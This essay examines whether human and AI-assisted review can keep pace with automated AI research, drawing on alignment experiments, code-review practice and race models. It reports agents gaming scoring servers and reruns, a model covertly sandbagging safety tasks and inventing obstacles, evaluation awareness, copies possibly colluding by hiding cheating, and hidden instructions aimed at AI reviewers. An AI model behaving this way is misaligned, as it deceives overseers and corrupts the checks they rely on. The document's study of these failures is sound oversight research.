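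Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers have to rely on proxies to judge whether a very capable model would betray people, because they can't safely put it in situations where it could do serious harm and see what it does. They call this kind of work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They conclude that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of a model's safety even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

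Even without any trickery, ruling out rare lies takes many tests. Suppose a model lies in one situation out of 10,000. A reviewer who tests 1,000 situations has about a 90% chance of seeing no lies. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the reviewer needs about 30,000 tests without a single lie. A computer can run that many, but somebody has to make sure that the situations resemble real use and that the grader can recognise a lie.

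The tests also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's own results for Mythos Preview. Only about 1% of test transcripts contained a statement from the model that it was being evaluated, but tools that read its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more. A reviewer can't fix this by running more tests of the same kind, because the model may recognise all of them.

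Checking whether a training method makes a model honest may well be harder than inventing the method, since an agent can propose a plausible one in minutes.

### What Anthropic's agents did in April

Anthropic has tried to make alignment research easier to check by turning an alignment problem into one with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

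The models were small, with about half a billion parameters in the teacher and 4 billion in the student. In the main task, the student had to say which of two chat replies was better. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The "best possible score" is what the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible score were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would put the student at 64.6%, and recovering 97% would put it at 79.4%. (Those accuracies are invented, but the percentages of the gap are the real results.)

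Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its attempts. People gave each one a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much as the researchers had.

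The score measured how often the student's answers matched the correct ones on data the student hadn't trained on. It didn't show whether a method would work on other tasks or models, so the researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. The better one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

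Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The method that recovered 97% therefore seems not to have been tried at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect their setup was poor, because they used only a very simple way of eliciting preferences from the large model. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models, and there is no evidence yet that they work.

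The score also didn't show whether the agents had solved the intended problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. Others trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest.

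The researchers say they caught and disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of them. When they patched the tests, the agents found new ways to cheat. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were also in effect tuning their methods to the test data. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only at an extreme limit of around 10 in hundreds of hours of work.

Still, this experiment, which Leike co-authored, is decent evidence for his view. The team reports spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than it would have needed to invent them. It doesn't expect that to last, because agents rewarded only for results may eventually produce methods that nobody can follow.

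The measure depends on having the correct answers, though. The researchers could calculate how much of the gap the student recovered because they knew which replies people had preferred. When people really are the weaker party, nobody will have the correct answers, so nobody will be able to calculate the score that made this experiment easy to check.

### A second experiment, with ten scores

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came closer to measuring alignment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and cheating. For each behaviour, the agents optimised scores on several benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more hidden from them. The top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

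Most of the human effort went into choosing the tests. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers. A computer could then score roughly 150 methods for each behaviour without further human work. Each agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, so that people could follow what it had tried and the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Agents cheated in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a better score.

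In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scores 72%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Their safeguard against damaging a model's other abilities was fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by around 10 points in half of them, and each drop passed because it was within the margin of error. But the experiment shows that much alignment research can have measurable targets, even if nobody can measure honesty directly.

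### Capability research is easier to measure

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capability research has plenty of clear measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Agents can train directly on scores like these. Alignment research mostly lacks such measures, and it includes questions that no benchmark can settle, such as what a system should do when two people it works for give it conflicting instructions.

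Lermen's argument isn't a reply to Karpathy, but it exposes a problem with Karpathy's advice. If people leave the loop wherever there is an objective measure, they will mostly do so in capability research, while alignment results will still have to wait for human review.

Lermen probably overstates the difference. He says a model can't fake high performance, but the agents in the April experiment found several ways to get a high score without doing the intended work. The August experiment also found useful measures for ten alignment problems. The remaining difference is that users soon notice when a model writes bad code, but they may have no reason to complain about a model that only appears honest until its dishonesty matters.

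If a laboratory limits research to the pace of human review, it could still let agents freely optimise scores that a computer calculates, since people add little by looking at those results one at a time. It would be safer to require a human decision before the laboratory uses the results, because a reliable measurement that a model has become more capable doesn't show that anyone is ready for it. Exempting these results entirely would free most capability research while the harder alignment questions waited for review.

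### How much cheaper does checking have to get?

Reviewers can fall behind even where checking research is far easier than producing it. Leike's figures imply that writing a paper takes about 83 times as long as reviewing it. If the same ratio holds for AI research and output grows at the rate Lermen projects, reviewers would fall behind only 3.7 years later than if checking took as long as producing. Hiring more reviewers would likewise only delay the problem.

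After that, the time needed to check each result would have to fall as fast as output grows. A review that takes 12 hours would have to take 20 minutes three years later.

People can easily keep up with some kinds of results, because once they have written a good test, a computer can apply it to a thousand programs or a million. Other results may still need almost as much human time each. Suppose that nine in ten of the fictitious laboratory's 20,000 weekly results come with a good test and take a person only five minutes each to look over, while the rest still take four hours each. The 18,000 easy results take 1,500 hours and the 2,000 hard ones take 8,000. The total of 9,500 hours is far less than the 80,000 needed to review everything carefully, and not much more than the 8,000 that the reviewers have.

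If the laboratory then automated the five-minute checks completely, its reviewers could barely keep up. But if output doubled with the same mix of easy and hard results, the hard ones alone would take 16,000 hours to review, and better tests for the easy ones wouldn't reduce that time. Amdahl's law applies to the reviewers' own work too. To keep up, the laboratory would have to make the hard results quicker to judge or produce fewer of them.

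## Can AI-assisted review keep up with AI-produced research?

A laboratory that has too few reviewers for its hard results can have AI do part of the review. If a reviewer who used to spend four hours on one result can then cover ten in the same time, a limit based on review capacity holds back much less research. Whether this works depends on how much more a reviewer can cover per hour with AI's help, and on which errors are missed as a result.

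### How AI stretches a reviewer's hour

The most common tool is an automated reviewer, an AI agent that reads proposed work and looks for faults. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses these reviewers. Several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the system ranks the reports that pass by severity. A person can then start from a short list of likely problems instead of the whole change.

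An automated reviewer is more useful if it can run experiments. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) gives the example of a paper that reports a gain of half a percent on an image-recognition test. An AI that imitates human referees will praise the paper's novelty and complain about missing citations, while one that works as an auditor will rerun the experiment with different random seeds to see whether the gain was luck, and give the human reviewer the logs.

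Reviewers can't settle some questions by rerunning anything, such as whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe to use. Debate, one of the main ideas in scalable oversight, is one approach to these questions. One AI attacks an argument, another defends it, and a person judges. Proponents hope that people can recognise a flaw once a critic points to the exact step, even if they would never have found it alone.

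Summaries save the most time but also hide the most, because the reader sees only what the AI included. You et al. count them as real help only when they summarise evidence that somebody can check, rather than the author's own account of the work.

A laboratory can also arrange its reviewers in tiers. A cheap monitor reads everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable model, which passes the worst of them to a person. Anthropic monitors its own agents this way, and about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts reach a person each week.

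### What keeping up requires

Let H be the human hours available for review each week and m the number of results reviewed per human hour at the stated standard. Weekly review capacity is then H × m. The fictitious laboratory's 400 reviewers have a total of 8,000 hours a week. Without AI, each reviewer covers a quarter of a result per hour, so together they cover 2,000 results a week. For them to cover all 20,000, AI has to raise m tenfold, to 2.5 results an hour.

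That would be enough if output stayed constant. If output grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Lermen uses, and the staff stays the same, m has to grow 3.3-fold a year too.

| | Results a week | Human time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20,000 | 24 minutes |
| After one year | 66,000 | 7 minutes |
| After two years | 218,000 | 2 minutes |
| After three years | 719,000 | 40 seconds |

Hiring 50% more reviewers every year would lower the required growth in m to 2.2-fold.

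Nobody can examine a hard result in 40 seconds, so m can be high only if people examine few results and AI settles the rest. Suppose AI reads all 20,000 results and flags 2,000, and people spend four hours on each of those. As in the earlier example, 5% of results (1,000) are wrong, and a four-hour review catches 80% of the wrong ones it covers. If the AI flags 80% of the wrong results, people catch 640 and 360 get through, less than half of the 800 that get through when people spend 24 minutes on each result.

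But if the AI flags only 20% of the wrong results, 840 get through, and the laboratory would have done slightly better without the AI. The reviewers are equally busy in both cases, so the laboratory can't tell from their workload which case it is in.

A manager can therefore double m just by telling the AI to flag half as many results, but raising m without letting more errors through is much harder.

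### The case for letting AI do the reading

The software researcher Martin Monperrus, who also wrote *The End of Code Review*, thinks people should not check what machines produce. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". In his view, review works only when the producer and the checker work at similar speeds. Otherwise, reviewers burn out, cut corners and eventually approve everything, so he sees having AI do both the writing and the reviewing as the only stable arrangement.

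Monperrus describes overload well, but his rule is based on the assumption that nobody can slow the producer down, and a laboratory can. A checker that matches the producer's speed can also still be wrong. If it makes the same mistakes as the producer, it would quickly approve a great deal of bad work.

You et al. reach a similar conclusion from a model of academic peer review. They define verification pressure as R × C / B, where R is the number of claims that arrive in a period, C is the amount of checking needed to get decisive evidence about one claim, and B is the amount of checking the field can do in that period. When the pressure rises above 1, reviewers can properly check only a fraction of the claims, equal to 1 divided by the pressure, and they judge the rest by appearances.

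In this model, the correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

where r measures how much misleading appearances vary compared with true quality. At a pressure of 10, which is the fictitious laboratory's position without AI, q is 0.1. The correlation is then 0.74 if r is 1, and 0.49 if r is 4. The incentives also get worse. When checks are rare, authors gain more by making their work look good, and past a certain point a rational author puts no effort into getting it right.

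You and colleagues call keeping AI out of review "a strategy for certain defeat", because the number of claims grows exponentially while the supply of human attention doesn't. The argument is weaker for a laboratory that limits its research to what it can review. Refusing AI help would slow its research but wouldn't necessarily overwhelm its reviewers. The point about incentives applies better to such a laboratory, because agents trained against a reviewer's verdicts have much the same reason as authors submitting papers to make weak work look strong.

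Another proposal is to spend people's time on something that grows more slowly than output. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that governance keeps up with more capable agents only if each change takes less effort to govern as changes become more frequent. Machines would do every check that can be mechanical, and accountable people would have the final say on decisions rather than on individual changes, which are far more numerous. That would help as long as decisions stay rare.

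### What happened on the Claude Code team

The Claude Code team already uses much of this arrangement. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Before anyone else sees a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the work without having seen how the first one produced it. The change then goes through more tests, the bug-hunting agents and a separate security review. A classifier estimates the risk and sets the number of human approvals required at zero, one or two, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's staff then use the new version before customers get it.

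Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes in total. These results are the best evidence so far that AI can raise m in practice without an obvious loss of quality.

The team aims for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, as long as reversals and incidents don't increase. It wants to minimise the total time people spend reviewing code and repairing what bad code breaks.

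Some of the safety comes from the team being able to quickly switch off a faulty feature or restore the previous version. A flaw inside a trained model is harder to undo, and the team can't undo a fault that nobody has noticed.

Anthropic has also tested its automated reviewer on past bugs that caused incidents on claude.ai. The company estimates that the tool would have stopped about a third of them before release if it had examined every code change. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so this would have been a real gain.

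### A filter for research results

Many research results, unlike code, don't come with tests that a machine can run. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case with mathematical proofs, without letting their AI use a proof checker such as Lean. Most attempted solutions in difficult research are wrong and the few right ones are valuable, so the team wanted a filter that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while losing at most a small, fixed share of the right ones.

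The OSVerify system works in two steps. First, an AI looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter. A second AI then checks each alleged error separately, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It makes each judgement 16 times to reduce the effect of chance. If it confirms any such error, OSVerify rejects the solution.

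Judging one specific alleged error may be easier than judging an entire proof. Nie and colleagues tested this, and the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged alleged errors, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of good from bad.

One experiment compared OSVerify with simple voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times. Each method could wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. On research-level problems, with one of the two models tested, voting rejected 36% of the invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 58%, or 62% after extra training for the second AI. On problems from the Putnam, a hard university competition, voting rejected 38%, OSVerify 70%, and OSVerify with the extra training 90%. On average, OSVerify left people 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, or 57% fewer with the extra training.

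Nie and colleagues also give a formula for the number of solutions people must read for each valid one that gets through:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid, T is the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and F is the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. If 1% are valid, people without a filter have to read 100 solutions to find each valid one. With the trained version of OSVerify, they read about 40 on research-level problems and 12 on competition problems. They therefore find about 2.5 times as many valid solutions per hour of reading on research-level problems, and 8 times as many on competition problems. If output grows 3.3-fold a year, these gains would offset roughly 9 months and 21 months of growth, respectively.

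These gains may be conservative, because the researchers chose fairly weak models to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the AI. But they set the rejection threshold using the valid solutions in the test itself, which is easier than setting it in advance for new work.

After switching to leading models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction.

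People read everything OSVerify passes, so nobody has to trust its approval. Its mistakes can waste reviewers' time or lose a discovery, but they don't put an unexamined result into use. However, such a filter saves much time only when most of the work is bad. At the fictitious laboratory, where 95% of results are right, the same formula shows that a filter as good as the trained OSVerify would save reviewers only about 3% of their reading for each valid result. To save much more, the laboratory would have to let AI approve work that no person reads.

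### When AI help made people worse at finding errors

AI usually works alongside a person before it approves anything alone, and the largest experiment on that arrangement in research review had a discouraging result. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce some of the numerical results of a published social science study from the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two further tests of the findings.

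Thirty-three teams worked without AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. Another 35 had to rely on ChatGPT and could not read the article, the data or the code themselves.

| | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.36 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.63 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 |

Teams with AI help reproduced results about as often as teams without it, and no faster, but found fewer than half as many major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some AI-assisted teams relied on ChatGPT too much. Among all the AI-assisted teams, those that used it less found more errors, but this comparison was exploratory. In another exploratory comparison, the gap in major errors found appeared only among teams using Stata, one of the two statistics programs in the study.

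The 37% figure is out of date, since it comes from an experiment that ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The journal version of the study, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), describes the AI-led result as probably a lower bound. On CORE-Bench, a test in which AI reruns the code behind published papers, Anthropic reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

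The result for AI-assisted teams may hold for longer, because it depends on how people behave when they have help. A better AI would find more errors itself, which could easily make up for some human laziness. But the experiment suggests that adding the AI's catch rate to the person's could overestimate the team's, because the person's own rate can fall when an AI is helping.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

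Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%.

In general, the share of faults that both miss is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed faults that the second also misses. Testing each reviewer separately doesn't reveal that second number. Anthropic's study of old bugs gives a rough idea of it. The automated reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs that had got past people, so it would have missed the other two thirds. If people miss 10% of bugs and the same proportion holds for all of them, adding the AI reduces the misses to about 6.7%, a long way from 1%. (Bugs that cause incidents are probably harder to spot than most, so the true figure may be better.)

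Extra copies of the same reviewer soon stop helping. Suppose a model misses 10% of faults, half because of blind spots that all its copies share and half by chance. Two copies together miss about 5.3%, five miss 5.0%, and so do a hundred. When Nie and colleagues added votes, performance likewise rose at first and then levelled off.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reports that the whole Claude Code review process runs on Claude. The developer's own process adds a model from another company. In 51 cases, that model reviewed a change Claude had already reviewed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong, so a person or an automated system has to check them.

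The developer calls these numbers a signal rather than a benchmark, which seems right. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 cases came from a single large change. Some bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were real, so any blind spot of its own could have affected the count.

The developer's repeated trials show the problem more clearly. On one coding task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, GPT-6 Sol repeatedly left out the same instruction. Switching to a different model often removed mistakes that persisted when the same model was run again.

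Using different models doesn't make their errors independent, though. No company's model passed one of the developer's tasks. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in an early version of a number theory proof that human readers missed, as did 12 rounds of AI review using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. OSVerify eventually found it, perhaps because it searched differently.

Shared errors matter even more if they come from a model's aims. If a model has learned to cheat on its tests, copies of it might not report the cheating when they review one another's work, and a hundred approvals from those copies could then be no stronger evidence than one.

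### Weaker reviewers for stronger researchers

A laboratory could avoid some shared faults by having an older, better-understood model review a newer model's work, but the older model would often be less capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured how much this gap matters in four games between AI systems.

The study describes the gap in capability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. When two players are 400 points apart, the weaker one is expected to score about 9% of the points. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The success rates fell further at larger gaps.

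Those figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to work. If four stages each succeed 90% of the time, the chain succeeds only 66% of the time.

Competitive games are a harsh test of supervision because the stronger side is trying to beat the supervisor. Most faulty research results are honest mistakes, which a weaker model should be much better at finding. The game results are a guide to what happens if agents try to get bad work approved, which is what supporters of a review-based limit worry about most.

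An older model may be too weak to review the newest model's research, and a copy of the newest model may share its faults. Using a rival company's best model reduces both problems, but requires the laboratory to show a competitor its unreleased research.

### Reviewers that leave the problem to somebody else

Adding AI reviewers can also fail because none of them takes responsibility for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

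A single agent chose more safely than a team of one project manager and eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With two of the weaker models, the gap was only 1 and 5 points. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so a laboratory can't predict from one task how a team will behave on another.

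Review didn't reliably fix the problem. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of this closed the gap on the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they saw because their own assignment was only one part of the system.

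The team chose about as safely as a single agent when the manager had written down the safety requirements and one coder was responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. These changes are easy to make, so the study is less discouraging for AI-assisted review than it first appears. Still, it means a laboratory can't measure its review capacity by counting reviewers.

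*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different failure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capability research. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

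Reviewing other agents' research is arguably a kind of safety work. OpenAI's result shows why good scores on ordinary code aren't enough to establish that the model would review well, though it doesn't show that the model would review badly. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between ordinary code and safety work, so a laboratory would also have to test each new model before trusting it as a reviewer.

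Monitors that examine a model's internal activity might catch things that don't appear in its written output. Anthropic already runs some that translate this activity into text. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Who checks the AI reviewers?

If a second AI checks the first, somebody has to check the second, and adding a third to do that leaves the same problem with the third. At some point people have to decide that a reviewer is good enough, which they can do by testing it on faults they already know about. According to the developer's account, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to its AI reviewer only if the reviewer's score on those cases improves.

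This is the most promising way for people to keep up. Testing an AI reviewer on 300 known faults takes the same effort whether it will read 20,000 results or 2 million. People would then spend their hours on the quality of the reviewer, and m could grow as fast as the laboratory could buy computing power.

A fixed miss rate lets through more errors as output grows. If output rises 3.3-fold and the laboratory wants no more undetected errors than before, the reviewer's miss rate has to fall by the same factor. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, people need to test the reviewer on about 300 faults and have it catch them all. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. The number of test faults therefore grows as fast as output, unless people accept more errors. AI can write the test faults too, but it may leave out the kinds it can't detect.

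Tests on known faults also become a worse guide to an AI reviewer's reliability once agents adapt to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in academic publishing for *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, and warn that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are when authors can query them and adjust their papers. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and experiments have raised AI reviewers' scores without improving the evidence. Agents that train on a reviewer's verdicts can make far more attempts to raise their scores than any human author.

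People can guard against this by fully reviewing a random sample of what the AI approved. In the earlier example, the AI passes 18,000 results that people don't read. If the laboratory set aside a tenth of its review time, people could examine 200 of those each week. They would find about two wrong results a week if the AI flags 80% of errors, and about seven if it flags only 20%. After a month or two, the laboratory would know roughly how well the AI catches errors, at least those that people can recognise.

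Tests like these could fairly soon justify considerable trust in AI reviewers of routine code, because faults tend to become apparent and teams can undo them. When a reviewer assesses a claim that a new model is honest, people have few known answers to test it against and may not recognise the reviewer's mistakes. A good record on code is weak evidence that a reviewer can judge such claims well.

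A laboratory would also have to keep up the sampling after the AI reviewer began to look dependable. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a software team that let developers merge changes with only an AI's approval. The team had agreed to keep asking people to look at risky changes, but within a few weeks it dropped most of the habits it had agreed on. This is one developer's account, though it fits the way people's attention fades when an automated process seems to work.

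Code review also helps a team share an understanding of what it is building, as the Claude Code team acknowledges, and even a faultless AI reviewer would not replace that. In *Agentic Code Review*, Addy Osmani (writing as addyo), who co-wrote the team's post, describes how engineers used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team now says that nobody has a complete picture of the code in their head. If research goes the same way, a rising m will partly reflect how much of the research people have stopped following.

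## Would competition override the limit?

A laboratory that waits for its reviewers does less research than a rival that doesn't. Suppose the fictitious laboratory with 400 reviewers has a competitor with the same staff and the same agents. If one result in five needs full review, the limit halves the laboratory's speed, leaving it six months behind after a year. If every result needs full review, it falls nearly 11 months behind in that time. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because the competitor would lose time to mistakes that reviewers would have caught. Customers and investors might then leave for the competitor, so managers would either drop the limit or keep it as a formality.

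The argument that competition would override the limit predates automated AI research. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) made a broader version of it, that companies in a race will invest less in responsible development because speed is worth more when a competitor might finish first.

### Two laboratories, two games

The argument is easier to test as a game between two laboratories, each of which can either limit its research to the pace of review or race. The payoffs below are made up, and higher numbers are better.

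| This laboratory | Its rival | Payoff in the first game | Payoff in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Limits | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Limits | 4 | 2 |
| Limits | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to today's AI companies.

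The second game differs from the first only in that a laboratory racing against a restrained rival gets 2 instead of 4, because unreviewed research endangers the racer too. If each laboratory expects the other to hold back, neither now gains by cheating. But mutual racing is also stable, because a laboratory that holds back alone still gets 0.

In the second game, each laboratory's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If a laboratory thinks its rival will keep to the limit with probability p, limiting its own research is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The limit is better when p is above 50%. If racing while the rival kept to the limit were worth 2.8 instead of 2, p would have to be above 83%.

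Whether the first game turns into the second depends on how dangerous unreviewed research is. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 4, but with probability q it ends in a failure that leaves the racer with nothing. Racing is then worth 4(1 − q), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint only when q is more than 25%. If q is the 5% to 10% that AI researchers typically gave in the surveys Gan cites, the laboratories would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. But a disaster that kills people is worse than a company losing all its value. If a laboratory's leaders count it as −16 instead of 0, restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival once q passes 5%.

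Two people can agree about the risk and still disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition between laboratories, if one of them thinks executives consider only profits.

### When rivals can hold back

Laboratories make this choice repeatedly, which makes the limit easier to sustain. Suppose each keeps to the limit until the other cheats, then races for good. Even in the first game, a laboratory that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps to the limit gets 3 every round. If a laboratory values each round at δ times the one before, keeping to the limit is at least as good as cheating when δ is at least 1/3. But if the rival needs four rounds to notice the cheating, δ has to be at least 0.76. The threat of racing also fails to deter cheating if there is no next round, for instance because the first laboratory to automate research completely would stay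 ahead forever.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a more realistic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing what alignment research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, but when it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

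They compare two outcomes, mutual racing and mutual pacing, and find that which of them is stable depends on the level of danger. When the danger is low, only racing is stable, as in the first game. At intermediate levels, both are stable, as in the second. When the danger is high enough, only pacing is stable. This would happen in the table if mutual racing were worth less than falling behind.

Their equations also say something about review. Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and let the danger above it be a constant yearly rate λ. Both do at least as well by pacing as by racing when

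λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose profits would grow at 20% a year if both firms raced. If people can safely keep up with research at half its full speed, pacing pays once the danger exceeds about 10% a year. If they can keep up at nine tenths of full speed, it pays at about 2%. Treating review capacity as the safety threshold is a stretch, but the implication seems right: better review tools make the limit cheaper, and rivals then need less fear to accept it.

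However, racing remains a possible equilibrium in the model even when safety progresses almost as fast as unrestrained development. Pacing is also harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide what it has built, because the firm can gain a bigger lead before its rival responds.

An earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while at moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If firms can quickly see what their rivals do, each may prefer to wait until the other has stopped, and at moderate trust this can destroy an agreement that would otherwise have held. Stopping becomes stable again only if detection is faster still.

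Clark concludes in *Import AI 468* that a slowdown needs ways to share and verify information about AI development. That is reasonable, but these models cover only two firms with the same payoffs. The real contest involves more firms and at least two governments.

### Which game are the laboratories playing?

Laboratories race, but that doesn't settle the question, because mutual racing is stable in both games. A better test would be how a laboratory acts when it knows its rivals are holding back, but nobody has seen that situation.

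Their leaders' statements fit the second game. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In June, Anthropic said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed for verifying a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The word "expects" leaves the company a way out, and the conditions aren't met today. Still, in a pure prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The offer therefore makes sense only if Anthropic thinks laboratories would prefer to hold back when their rivals do, or wants others to think so.

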